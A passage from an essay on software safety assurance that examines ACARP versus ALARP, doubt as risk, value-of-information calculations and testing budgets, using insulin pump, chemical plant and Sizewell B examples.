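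The argument about patients is weaker. Hawkins and colleagues say that the patients are generally considered responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. A lack of reports is evidence against tampering only to the extent that tampering would have led to reports. If there are no false reports, Bayes' rule gives

odds of tampering after hearing nothing = odds before × chance of hearing nothing if tampering occurs

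Suppose 50 patients have altered their pumps, and the manufacturer has a 2% chance of learning of each alteration. The chance that it hears of none is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the lack of reports would only cut the odds of tampering on that scale to about a third of what they were. If the chance of learning of each alteration were 20%, the chance of hearing of none would be about 1 in 70,000, and the lack of reports would be nearly conclusive. The manufacturer needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and it cannot learn that from the lack of reports.

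Several things could keep the figure low. Patients who alter a pump may keep quiet for fear of losing the warranty. If the alteration works, there is no harm to report. If it goes wrong, the patient's blood sugar may drop, but this can also happen after a missed meal, so a doctor may never suspect the pump. Knowing that the patients are responsible gives little reassurance, since a careful and knowledgeable patient might alter a pump to control their blood sugar better. If the pump is new, the only possible reports are about other pumps.

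For insensitivity, Hawkins and colleagues say the pump's own consistency checks would reveal tampering with high probability and raise an alarm. But the checks are part of the pump that the patient has altered, and may no longer work. Even if they do, the alarm goes to the patient, who already knows about the tampering. It would be more useful if the pump also reported each alarm to the manufacturer. Then the absence of alarms would be good evidence that tampering was rare, provided the checks were hard to disable. In that design, both grounds would depend on the same checks, although the diagram shows them as separate.

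Hawkins's later version is better because somebody has looked for counter-evidence instead of waiting for it. The developers claim that nobody has a credible way to modify the pump after it leaves the factory, and support this with pre-release tests that show it to be tamper-proof. The claim still goes further than the tests, because Dijkstra's remark about bugs applies to tampering too. The testers can show only that the methods they tried did not work, and a patient with more time or a better idea might succeed.

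Another of Hawkins's possible responses to a challenge is to monitor the system in use. In the pump example he applies this only to new hazards, but it would also suit tampering. If the manufacturer inspected 300 pumps that patients had sent in for servicing and found none altered, then, as with the clean test runs, a tampering rate much above 1% would be hard to believe (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The manufacturer would still have to ask whether patients who alter their pumps send them in.

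### When small doubts add up

So far, developers have justified each deficit separately. Suppose a safety case depends on 50 claims, and the developers have left each with a 1% chance of being false, which they consider negligible. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A false claim doesn't always lead to an accident, but the managers who accept the system may be surprised by a 39% chance that at least one claim is false.

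Hawkins and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to risk, where showing that each hazard is acceptable does not show that the total risk is acceptable. They say that the safety case author must also argue for overall confidence, but they give no method for working it out. Because it may be impractical to argue for confidence in every assertion in a large safety case, they suggest giving priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. Any list of deficits then leaves out those in the assertions that nobody examined.

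Judging deficits one at a time also makes the result depend on how the developer divides them. If nobody has checked any of the software's ten modules for infinite loops, the developer could list that as one serious deficit or ten negligible ones. A developer who lists ten would have no duty to address them.

The cost test can fail in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an independent dose limiter costs £50,000 and would deal with 20 deficits, with a benefit of £4,000 for each. The limiter costs 12.5 times its benefit for any one deficit, so a developer who considered the deficits one at a time could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. But its total benefit is £80,000, which is more than it costs. Developers should therefore compare a treatment's cost with its total benefit, not only with its benefit for the deficit that led them to consider it.

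Shared causes matter most when an author relies on several lines of evidence for the same claim. Suppose tests and a simulation both support the claim that the dose is right, and each has a 5% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, both will mislead in only 0.25% of cases. But if both compare the software with the same table of expected doses, there may be a 2% chance that the table is wrong and misleads both. If that 2% is part of each 5%, both will mislead in about 2.1% of cases, more than eight times as often. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to check whether separate lines of argument share a deficit.

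A shared cause also means that one discovery can count against several claims. In Hawkins's 2025 example, developers learn from experience with earlier pumps that their list of hazards omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials. They add the hazard, then argue that the list is complete, partly because experienced people drew it up by a rigorous process. But that process missed a hazard, and the developers should find out why before they rely on it for the rest of the list.

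The remaining difficulty comes from excusing one deficit by pointing to evidence elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues allow this if the author justifies it at the level of the whole confidence argument, but the reasoning can easily become circular. In the pump example, an error in the design document is acceptable because testing would reveal it. When asked how the testers know what the pump should do, the developers answer that the design document specifies it. Each answer sounds reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that part of the case. To catch the circle, the author could record which evidence each excuse depends on and follow the chain until it reaches evidence that doesn't depend on the rest, such as a clinician's own calculation of the correct dose.

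## Is doubt about safety itself a risk?

Developers who follow York's procedure treat a gap in knowledge much as British law treats a hazard. They sort gaps into the same three classes and weigh them against cost in a similar way. This makes sense only if doubt about safety is enough like a risk.

York's guidance was not the first to propose ACARP or to compare it with ALARP. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, attribute ACARP to a study group on computers in the British nuclear industry, which reported in 1998. They call it "a subset of ALARP", which implies that doubt is already part of risk. If so, it is unclear why anybody needs a second criterion.

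### Doubt inside the estimate

Suppose an operator claims that the system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency fails on 1 demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The operator is 95% sure of this, and thinks that if the claim is false, the system fails on 1 demand in 100. The overall chance that it fails on the next demand is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

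which is about six times the claimed figure. If the plant needs the system once a year, and a failure would do £100 million of harm, the expected harm is £59,500 a year. Of that, £50,000 comes from the 5% doubt. (These figures are invented.)

ALARP already covers that £50,000. If the operator is considering a backup that would catch every failure, its benefit is the whole £59,500. A second criterion that required the operator to work on the 5% doubt as well, for a benefit of £50,000, would count the same harm twice, because with the backup in place those failures would hurt nobody. The disproportion factor can add a third count, since HSE regards a higher factor as partial compensation for imprecise estimates.

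York's method avoids the crudest form of this mistake because developers judge a deficit by its impact on the safety position, which is small when there is a reliable backup. But if a doubt matters only through its effect on expected harm, ACARP still seems to be the same principle as ALARP.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain why more doubt usually means more risk. A failure rate cannot be below zero but could be far higher than anyone expects, so an assessor's beliefs about it are usually lopsided. They model these beliefs with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The average rate is then higher than the most likely one:

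log₁₀(average ÷ most likely value) ≈ 0.65σ²

where σ measures the spread of the assessor's beliefs. At σ = 1.2 the average is nearly ten times the most likely value. In one of their examples, the assessor thinks a rate of 3 in 1,000 most likely, but is only 67% sure that it is below 1 in 100. The average is then 1 in 100.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a real type of safety system. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than 1 demand in 100, yet their answers implied an average failure rate of about 1 in 100.

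### From doubt to a chance of failure

The operator of the chemical plant could say how bad the system would be if the claim were false. Many assessors can say only that they are 95% sure of the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues derive the highest chance of failure consistent with such a statement.

Let *y* be the claimed limit on the probability of failure per demand, and *x* the assessor's doubt that the true probability is below *y*. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of the true probability over everything the assessor believes. To make that average as high as possible, assume the worst in each case:

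- With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true, and the probability of failure is at most *y*. Assume that it is exactly *y*.
- With probability *x* the claim is false, and the probability of failure could be anything above *y*. Assume that it is 1, so the system always fails.

This gives

chance of failure ≤ (1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With 5% doubt about a claim of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about 5%. The size of the claim makes almost no difference, since a claim of 1 in a million would also give a bound of about 5%.

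Safety assessors sometimes argue that if the evidence points to 1 in 10,000, they can safely claim 1 in 1,000. Setting *y* to 0.0001 and the bound to 0.001 gives *x* ≈ 0.0009, so the assessor must be 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 claim. To show 1 in 100,000 in this way, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence in a claim stronger than 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anybody would believe them if they did.

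The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s involved an argument of this kind. As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), the computerised protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant's safety case, including a simpler hardware backup, showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. It was never clear how confident they had to be in the new figure. If an assessor was 99% confident of it and could say nothing more, the worst-case chance of failure on a demand would be about 1 in 91, eleven times worse than the figure the regulators accepted.

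### Relaxing the worst case

The bound is high because it assumes that a system that is worse than claimed fails every time. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, give a real case of this, the Ariane 5 rocket, whose design fault made its first flight certain to fail. But the assumption is very pessimistic for a system that has already worked at least once.

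An assessor could instead limit how wrong the claim can be. If the true failure probability is at most 100 times the claimed one, the bound becomes *y*(1 + 99*x*). With 5% doubt about a claim of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.000595, the same as for the chemical plant. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such a limit but think it harder to defend, presumably because the assessor would have to know how bad an unknown fault could be.

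Successful operation is a better reason to relax the bound. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000, and calculate the bound after a run without failures:

| Demands without a failure | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 |
| 1 | 0.0133 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 50 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 |

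A single success shows that the system does not always fail, and 50 successes cut the bound to less than a fiftieth of its starting value. This holds only if the demands resemble real use and somebody would notice any failure. The bound never falls below 0.0005, because the assessor has not said how far below the claim the true figure might be.

The assessor can get below that limit by allowing that the system may have no relevant faults. If 90 of the 95 percentage points of confidence are confidence in a faultless system, the bound after 1,000 demands without a failure is 0.000027. Bishop and colleagues admit that 90% might seem unreasonably strong, but they think experts would rather argue that a simple, formally verified program may be completely correct than that a complex program, certain to contain faults, almost never fails.

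The same 5% doubt can therefore mean a chance of failure of about 0.0006 or about 0.05, depending on what the assessor assumes about undiscovered faults. The assessor has to make that assumption before using the doubt to calculate expected harm.

### When the same estimate needs different treatment

A risk estimate gives how often a system is likely to fail, while assurance concerns how well anyone knows this. Habli and colleagues stress that these are different measures, although they want the assurance to match the system's required failure rate. They add that most software safety arguments are about how well people know whether the product is good.

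Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, draw the distinction on the usual ALARP diagram. They surround the estimated risk with a window of uncertainty, whose size depends on factors such as the analysts' competence and the limits of their tools. Two systems can have the same estimated risk in the tolerable region, but with one system's window extending into the unacceptable region.

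Some researchers conclude that a single probability is the wrong way to represent doubt. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) use belief theory instead. An observer of an indicator light might give 0.2 to its being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. An ordinary probability would require the observer to divide the 0.3 between on and off. Keeping it separate represents ignorance more honestly, but an operator can't decide whether to buy a backup from that alone. To calculate expected harm, somebody still has to allocate the 0.3, and putting all of it on the bad side is the same kind of worst case as before. Guiochet and colleagues also set disbelief to zero when they apply the theory to safety cases, so their model has no place for counter-evidence.

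A better argument for the distinction uses only ordinary probability. Suppose two protection systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the next demand. Engineers know that this is the true rate for system A. System B has a 90% chance of being faultless and a 10% chance of failing at a rate of 1 in 100 demands.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the next demand | 0.1% | 0.1% |
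| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands | 63% | 10% |
| Effect of 500 clean tests | None, since the rate is already certain | The chance that B is the bad kind falls from 10% to 0.07% |

System B is much safer over its lifetime, although the engineers know less about it. Strigini and Wright prove a general version of this result. If each system could carry on after failing, A and B would have the same average number of failures. B would have about ten failures in the bad case and none otherwise, but if the first failure destroys the plant, the other nine never happen.

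This seems to contradict Bloomfield and colleagues, who found that doubt increases risk. But they kept the *most likely* failure rate fixed, so greater uncertainty raised the average, whereas Strigini and Wright keep the *average* fixed. If a regulator agrees an average with the developer and then insists on a wider range of uncertainty to be cautious, the prediction of the system's lifetime safety will be more optimistic.

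The two systems also need different treatment. Testing is pointless for A, which needs a safeguard, but B is well worth testing before anybody pays for a safeguard. Somebody who had only the estimate of 1 in 1,000 could not tell the systems apart. We can still treat doubt as probability, but the decision depends on the whole spread of possible failure rates, not only the average.

A regulator might still prefer A for fear of blame. If B turned out to be the bad kind, an inquiry would find that the regulator had approved a system that failed on 1 demand in 100. Strigini and Wright observe that developers and regulators both have reason to prefer predictable systems, even when more accidents are expected from them. They suggest that Ariane 5's managers would have faced milder criticism if the fault had carried only a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the rocket. But fear of blame is a poor reason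 to accept a 63% chance of an accident instead of a 10% one.

### A test leaves the system as it was

ALARP is mostly about safeguards, which change the system or the way people use it. Habli and colleagues give the example of an air-to-air missile whose software must not launch it too early. Building two interlock components in different ways can reduce the chance of a premature launch. Engineers can learn more about that chance by testing and analysing each component, but this does not directly change it.

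In the chemical plant example, suppose an analysis would show for certain whether the claim of 1 in 10,000 is true. A good result, which has a 95% chance, would lower the estimated chance of failure from 0.000595 to 0.0001. A bad one would raise it to 0.01. Averaged over both results, the estimate is still 0.000595. If the operator would run the plant unchanged in either case, the analysis makes nobody safer. But if the operator would repair the system after a bad result until it met the claim, the chance of failure would be 0.0001 whatever the result.

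A good result lowers the estimated risk to about a sixth of what it was, but the system is no safer than before. An operator could easily claim too much credit by treating this drop as the effect of a very good safeguard. The benefit of an analysis depends on what somebody would do differently because of the result, and it has to be worked out before anyone knows that result.

The same reasoning raises a problem for the criterion's name. In the insulin pump example, the loop analysis would either raise the developers' confidence from 95% to about 99.5% or, with a 4.5% chance, reduce it to zero. The average is 0.955 × 99.5% + 0.045 × 0%, which is the 95% they started with. This is a general result in probability. People who update their beliefs correctly can expect a test to make them more certain *whether* a claim is true, but not more confident *that* it is true. "As confident as reasonably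 practicable" therefore makes sense only as a duty to find out whether the claim is true. A developer who instead tried to maximise confidence in the claim would do best to avoid any test that the system might fail.

British nuclear guidance already requires action when checks find weaknesses in safety software. Bishop and colleagues quote the safety assessment principles that HSE reissued in 2006, which require a team independent of the suppliers to check a safety system's finished software. If the checks reveal weaknesses in how the software was produced, the principles require measures that address those specific weaknesses. At Sizewell B, engineers ran extensive statistical tests on the protection software only after the regulators had licensed the reactor. The results supported the figure of 1 in 1,000, but the tests could have made the plant safer only if the operator had been prepared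 to act on a bad result.

### When good results lower confidence

Even a successful test can lower confidence in a safety claim. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analyse safety arguments with two independent lines of support, such as statistical testing and mathematical verification. In one plausible example, adding the second line cuts doubt to a third of its previous level. In other examples, a second line that entirely supports the claim leaves less confidence than the first line alone. They take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

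An invented example shows how it could. Developers think their software is equally likely to fail once in 2,000 demands or once in 100. There is also a 5% chance that the test oracle passes every result, right or wrong.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developers should be about 93% confident that they have the better software, because the worse software would almost certainly have failed by then. After 10,000 tests without a failure, their confidence should drop to about 53%, almost back to where it began. Even the better software should have failed about five times, so the most likely explanation is that the oracle is broken, in which case the test results are not evidence about the software.

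The effect would be weaker if the developers thought the software might be faultless, because a faultless program would also pass every test. They could avoid the effect by feeding the oracle some wrong answers to check that it rejects them, which would take far less effort than running 9,000 tests.

Psychologists have found that weak evidence for a conclusion can reduce people's belief in it, an effect that Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins discuss in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021). An assessor who reads a weak argument may reasonably wonder why the developer had nothing better to offer. For a developer following ACARP, adding favourable evidence is therefore not necessarily progress, and a deficit in the test equipment can matter more than the number of tests.

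### What ACARP adds to ALARP

If an operator's risk estimate already includes every doubt, with a probability and a consequence for each, then adding a separate allowance for doubt counts it twice. Few estimates include every doubt. HSE's example of the chemical plant explosion uses a single rate, and the calculation would have been the same whether the analysts were nearly certain of that rate or had guessed it. Raising the disproportion factor would not help the operator decide which doubts to investigate.

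ACARP is useful if it means that the operator must consider investigations alongside safeguards. The benefit of an investigation is then the harm that acting on its results would prevent, excluding any harm that a safeguard would prevent anyway. In principle this is still ALARP, as Bloomfield and colleagues say, because an investigation followed by a repair is one more way to reduce risk. In practice, an operator who lists only things that reduce risk directly will leave investigations out. The 1998 study group came close to this reading in its published recommendation. It asked for a definition of an "adequate" safety case that would help people decide how much confidence-building work to do, though it did not use the name ACARP.

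The criterion also covers doubts that nobody can assign a probability to, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, is more sympathetic to probabilistic methods than many in the field, but he finds no generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof. A calculation of expected harm will omit doubts that have no probability, whereas a developer who follows York's procedure has to name them and justify leaving them. But the cost test is weakest for these doubts, because the developer knows what an investigation would cost and has no figure for its benefit.

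## How would one price another piece of evidence?

Menon and colleagues describe addressing a deficit as "buying" more information about the system. They say that developers could in theory do a formal cost-benefit analysis of this, but they do not work through one. The insulin pump's missing check for infinite loops is a convenient example because the calculation is short and soon shows which number is hard to estimate.

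### What the money buys

Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning something before deciding the *value of information*. It is zero if no answer would change the decision. The manufacturer might still pay for an analysis it had no intention of acting on, for instance because a clean report could persuade a regulator to accept the pump. That benefit is commercial, so the developers should not count it when they work out how much harm the analysis would prevent.

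The analysis makes patients safer only if the code has the defect, the analysis detects it and the developers then fix it. Five quantities matter:

- *C* is the cost of the analysis.
- *p* is the probability that the code has the defect.
- *d* is the chance that the analysis detects the defect if it is there.
- *F* is the cost of fixing it.
- *L* is the expected harm, in money, if it stays.

The developers pay *C* whatever happens. With probability *p·d* they also pay *F* and prevent harm worth *L*. So

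sacrifice = *C* + *p·d·F*

benefit = *p·d·L*

and they may refuse the analysis if the sacrifice divided by the benefit is above the disproportion factor.

Someone who gave safety and money equal weight would pay up to *p·d*(*L* − *F*), the value of the information. Under ALARP, the cost of the fix has to be counted separately from the safety benefit, because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefit. The calculation also assumes that the developers would fix any defect they found. If *F* were more than the disproportion factor times *L*, they could leave even a known defect in place, and there would be no point in looking for it.

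### The loop analysis

Suppose, using invented figures, that the analysis costs £100,000 and would detect nine loops in ten, a fix would cost £200,000, and a loop left in the software would do £4 million of harm on average. That average allows for the chance that no patient ever triggers the loop. UKOPA values preventing a fatality at £2.5 million, so £4 million of harm is equivalent to 1.6 deaths.

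| Probability of a loop | Sacrifice | Benefit | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £109,000 | £180,000 | 0.6 | Run the analysis |
| 0.5% | £100,900 | £18,000 | 5.6 | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis refuses it, a factor of 10 requires it |
| 0.2% | £100,360 | £7,200 | 13.9 | Leave the deficit in place |

The sacrifice hardly changes from row to row, because the developers will probably never have to pay for a fix. The benefit falls in proportion to *p*. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the loop check when *p* is above about 2.9%, and a factor of 10 lowers that threshold to about 0.28%, or 1 in 358.

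An analysis can also raise false alarms. If there were a 20% chance of one, and it cost £50,000 to resolve, the ratio in the middle row would rise from 5.6 to 6.2, which would not change the conclusion. The cost of a fix is easier to underestimate. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, warns that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the software could become. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new, in which case *F* includes the cost of repeating the tests.

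The chance of detection depends on where the loop would be. At Sizewell B, the engineers' static analysis (examining code without running it) was the largest of its type ever attempted, yet Littlewood reports that it could not analyse some of the more complex parts of the code. A loop seems most likely to be in those parts. If the pump's code were similar and *d* were really 0.3, the ratio in the middle row would be 16.7 and the developers could refuse.

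Multiplying an average *d* by an average *L* can also mislead, because some defects are both more harmful and easier to find. Littlewood reproduces data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years. Tests that resemble real use mostly find the faults that users would meet often, and those tend to do the most harm. Suppose half of all possible loops would do £8 million of harm and the rest none, and tests would find 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The average harm is £4 million and the average chance of detection is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives £2 million of harm prevented per loop. The correct figure is half of 90% of £8 million, which is £3.6 million.

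### When a timer is the better buy

The developers could instead fit a watchdog timer to stop the pump if the software hangs. Suppose it costs £60,000 and prevents 95% of the harm from a loop. Its benefit is then 0.95 × *p* × £4 million. This gives the following ratios of sacrifice to benefit:

| Probability of a loop | Analysis alone | Timer alone | Analysis, with the timer already fitted | Timer, after a clean analysis |
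|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 5.6 | 3.2 | 112 | 31 |
| 0.2% | 13.9 | 7.9 | 279 | 79 |

The timer costs less than the analysis and prevents more harm, so it is the better buy in every row. The developers can see this without knowing *p*.

It also changes what developers may leave alone. At 0.2%, they could accept the deficit if they considered only the analysis. But the timer's ratio is 7.9, which is below the factor of 10, so they have to fit the timer.

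The order of the decisions matters too. At 5%, developers who fit the timer first can then refuse the analysis, having spent £60,000. If they run the analysis first and it is clean, enough doubt remains that a factor of 10 still requires the timer, and they spend £160,000 in total. Comparing all the options before buying any avoids the extra expense.

Evidence has an advantage over a safeguard that could itself do harm. UKOPA cites guidance from the Irish energy regulator that duty holders should weigh any risk a precaution creates against the risk it removes. A faulty timer might stop the pump when nothing is wrong, leaving a patient without insulin. Suppose these needless stops would do £8,000 of harm over the product's life. At 5% that hardly matters, because the timer prevents £190,000 of harm. At 0.2% it prevents only £7,600, so patients would be slightly safer without it. A timer is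 also only useful where stopping is safe, as it is for a pump that can sound an alarm but not for an aircraft's flight controls.

### Where does *p* come from?

The decision about the analysis depends mostly on *p*, the probability that the code has a loop. The developers don't know whether it has one because nobody has run the analysis, so they have to estimate *p* without the evidence that would help them find out.

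They could look at how often similar software has turned out to be faulty. Littlewood finds surprisingly little data on this, and notes that even good data would give only the average for a way of working, while individual programs vary around it. Otherwise they have to rely on expert judgement, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, but its record is mixed. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent civil aircraft have borne out the claims engineers made beforehand. But equally competent engineers got Ariane 5 wrong, and a study of physicists found them overconfident about their measurements.

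The developers need to know only whether *p* is above or below the threshold, which makes the circularity less damaging. But under a factor of 10, refusing the analysis is hard to justify. The threshold is then 1 in 358, so the developers must be more than 99.7% sure that there is no loop without having run the analysis that would look for one. To show from past projects, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 358 such routines contain a loop, they would need about 1,072 comparable routines, all checked and found to contain none. They would have that record only if someone had already been checking routines for loops as standard practice.

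Experts usually give a range of estimates for *p*. Suppose one says 0.2% and another says 5%. Because the sacrifice and the benefit are both linear in *p*, only the weighted average of the estimates matters for a single decision, and the higher estimate has far more influence on it. At 0.2% the ratio is 13.9 and the developers may refuse to run the analysis. If they give the 5% estimate a weight of 2%, the average rises to about 0.3% and the ratio falls to 9.4, so they have to run it. To refuse, they need a good reason to give the higher estimate almost no weight.

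If developers gave every alarming guess a weight of 2%, they could hardly ever stop gathering evidence, because someone can nearly always find a pessimist. The pessimist should have to give a reason for the guess, such as tangled code or a loop in the previous model's software.

The developers can also buy a better estimate of *p* before they decide on the analysis. Suppose they give the 0.2% figure a weight of 90% and the 5% figure a weight of 10%. The ratio is then about 4.1, so a factor of 10 requires the analysis. But perhaps an experienced programmer could read the code for a day and tell which figure is right. If it is 0.2%, skipping the analysis saves £100,360 and gives up a benefit of £7,200, which counts as £72,000 at a factor of 10, so the net gain is £28,360. There is a 90% chance of this outcome, so the day's reading is worth up to about £25,500, far more than it costs. The 90%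 is also a guess, but it would have to be badly wrong for the reading to be a waste of money.

None of this helps when *p* is close to the threshold. At 0.3% the ratio is 9.3 and at 0.25% it is 11.2, and no expert can tell those probabilities apart. A developer who chooses *p* after doing the sum can get either answer. The estimate should therefore be recorded before anyone calculates the ratio, and should preferably come from someone who isn't paying for the analysis. If the ratio is still too close to the threshold to decide, the developers should run the analysis, because the burden of proof is theirs.

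### Words or numbers?

Menon and colleagues think that in many cases a qualitative comparison of costs and benefits "will be more beneficial" than a formal one. One reason, given by Hawkins and colleagues, is that unless the evidence is purely statistical, people must first reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can then be expressed as a number, but they leave that step to anyone who finds it useful.

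The order they recommend is right. Developers who had not noticed that complex code might defeat the analysis would have put *d* at 0.9 and calculated a precise ratio from it. Hawkins and Kelly give some qualitative reasons to lower *d*, though not by how much. For example, an analysis relies on accurate assumptions about the model and the hardware, and a manual review is subjective and may not give the same result twice. A qualitative argument is also enough when one option is both cheaper and more effective, as with the timer.

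But most people would call both 0.5% and 0.2% "very unlikely", and with a factor of 10 the developers must run the analysis at 0.5% and may refuse it at 0.2%. It is probably best for them to work backwards by estimating the costs and the harm, finding the threshold, and then discussing whether they believe that fewer than 1 in 358 routines like this one contain a loop. Programmers can argue about that from experience, without anybody having to invent a value for *p*.

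Some schemes turn judgements into scores instead. *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020) describes guidance that the Civil Aviation Authority issued in 2010 on off-the-shelf equipment for air traffic services. Suppliers collect points for their evidence until they reach a target, which depends on how many fault-free hours the equipment must achieve. An appropriate development process earns 10 points if it is below the recommended level, 25 if it meets it and 30 if it exceeds it. Suppliers can then work out a price per point, including for the 5 extra points they would earn by improving a process beyond the recommended level. The scheme is easy to use, but points don't measure how likely the evidence is to reveal a defect, so the cheapest points may not make the system safer.

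Standish also built a tool for defence projects that accounts for how much money and time each piece of evidence would take. It records assessors' judgements in fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees of truth between yes and no, and searches for efficient combinations of evidence. A tool like this can help a project reach a given level of confidence with less money and time, but somebody still has to decide what that level should be.

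### The price of a clean run

For one kind of evidence, a run of tests without a failure, developers can calculate the quantity they need. A system that fails on a fraction *q* of demands passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the failure probability is below *q*, the developers choose *n* so that this is no more than 1%. In general,

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

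which gives these numbers of failure-free demands:

| Claim | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| Fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Strictly, 99% confidence means a system that falls short of the claim would pass the test at most 1% of the time. How sure the developers should be after the test depends on what they believed beforehand. If they started out thinking every failure probability was equally likely, they should end up about 99% sure that the claim is true.

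Each additional percentage point of confidence takes more demands than the last. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence takes 2,995 demands. Going from 95% to 99% takes another 1,608, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 2,302. Each tenfold cut in doubt takes about 2,302 demands but removes only a tenth as much doubt as the one before.

With a few more invented figures, this gives a point at which to stop testing. Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that the dosing software has a fault that makes it fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it has no fault. Each test costs £20, and the cost of a fix and the harm are the same as before. The developers test in batches of 2,302 demands, and if the fault exists, each batch has a 90% chance of revealing it.

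| Batch | Chance of the fault before the batch | Sacrifice | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | £64,000 | £360,000 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1% | £48,000 | £39,600 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.11% | £46,200 | £4,000 | 11.6 |

If every test passes, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require only one batch, and a factor of 10 would require a second but not a third. The Ministry of Defence's standard gave its suppliers no such stopping point. The number of batches depends only slightly on the initial 10% chance of a fault. Developers who began with 50% would have to run one more batch, at a cost of about £46,000.

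Like any inference from a clean run, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real demands and that somebody would recognise a failure. It also assumes that the tests are independent and the software does not change. Engineers tested Sizewell B's protection software intensively before it was licensed, but Littlewood notes that those tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so they could not support a direct claim about its reliability.

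A budget for 4,603 tests may not be enough either. If the software fails on 1 demand in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, it still has a 37% chance of failing at least once during the run. After a failure, the developers would fix the fault and, if they treat the repaired program as new, restart the count from zero.

They also cannot easily shorten the process by taking credit for all the faults they have fixed along the way. In one command and control system that Littlewood analyses, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

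Whether a clean run is feasible depends on how long each demand takes. At one minute each, 46,050 demands take 32 days, and at an hour each, more than five years. Systems that operate continuously are even harder to test. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours requires about 46,000 hours without a failure, which is also more than five years, and for a mean of 100,000 hours the test would last more than fifty years. Developers can share the hours among several copies of the system, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take more than 100 years even with 1,000 copies on test.

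Aviation regulators nevertheless approve such systems, and the safety record of commercial aircraft supports their decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that assessors start with some confidence that the system contains few critical faults or none, and can express that confidence as a probability. This leaves the same difficulty as in the loop analysis, because the assessors' starting confidence is an estimate of *p* that they can't check by testing.

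A change in the design can reduce the amount of evidence that anybody has to buy. Littlewood considers a complex safety system with a much simpler backup, an arrangement like the one at Sizewell B. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to prove correct. If a flaw in the backup is independent of failures in the main system, then

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ chance that the main system fails × chance that the backup is not perfect

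If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million. Testing the combined system to show this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure. The developers can instead test the main system on about 46,000 demands and pay for a proof that the backup, a simple device, is perfect, though somebody still has to judge whether the chance of an error in the proof is as low as 1%.

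## When should cost not decide, and what could replace it?

In the pump example, the more the loop analysis costs, the more easily the developers can refuse it. That seems fair when the pump is much like earlier ones, but less fair when evidence is expensive because hardly anyone understands the system yet.

### When evidence is expensive

Suppose two pumps each have a 2% chance of containing an infinite loop, and a loop would do £4 million of harm in either. (Figures in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.) One pump has a conventional design, and a £100,000 analysis would find nine loops in ten. The other runs on a new kind of processor that has no analysis tools yet, so the same analysis would cost £1 million. If fixing a loop costs £200,000, the ratio of sacrifice to benefit is 1.4 for the conventional pump and 13.9 for the new one.

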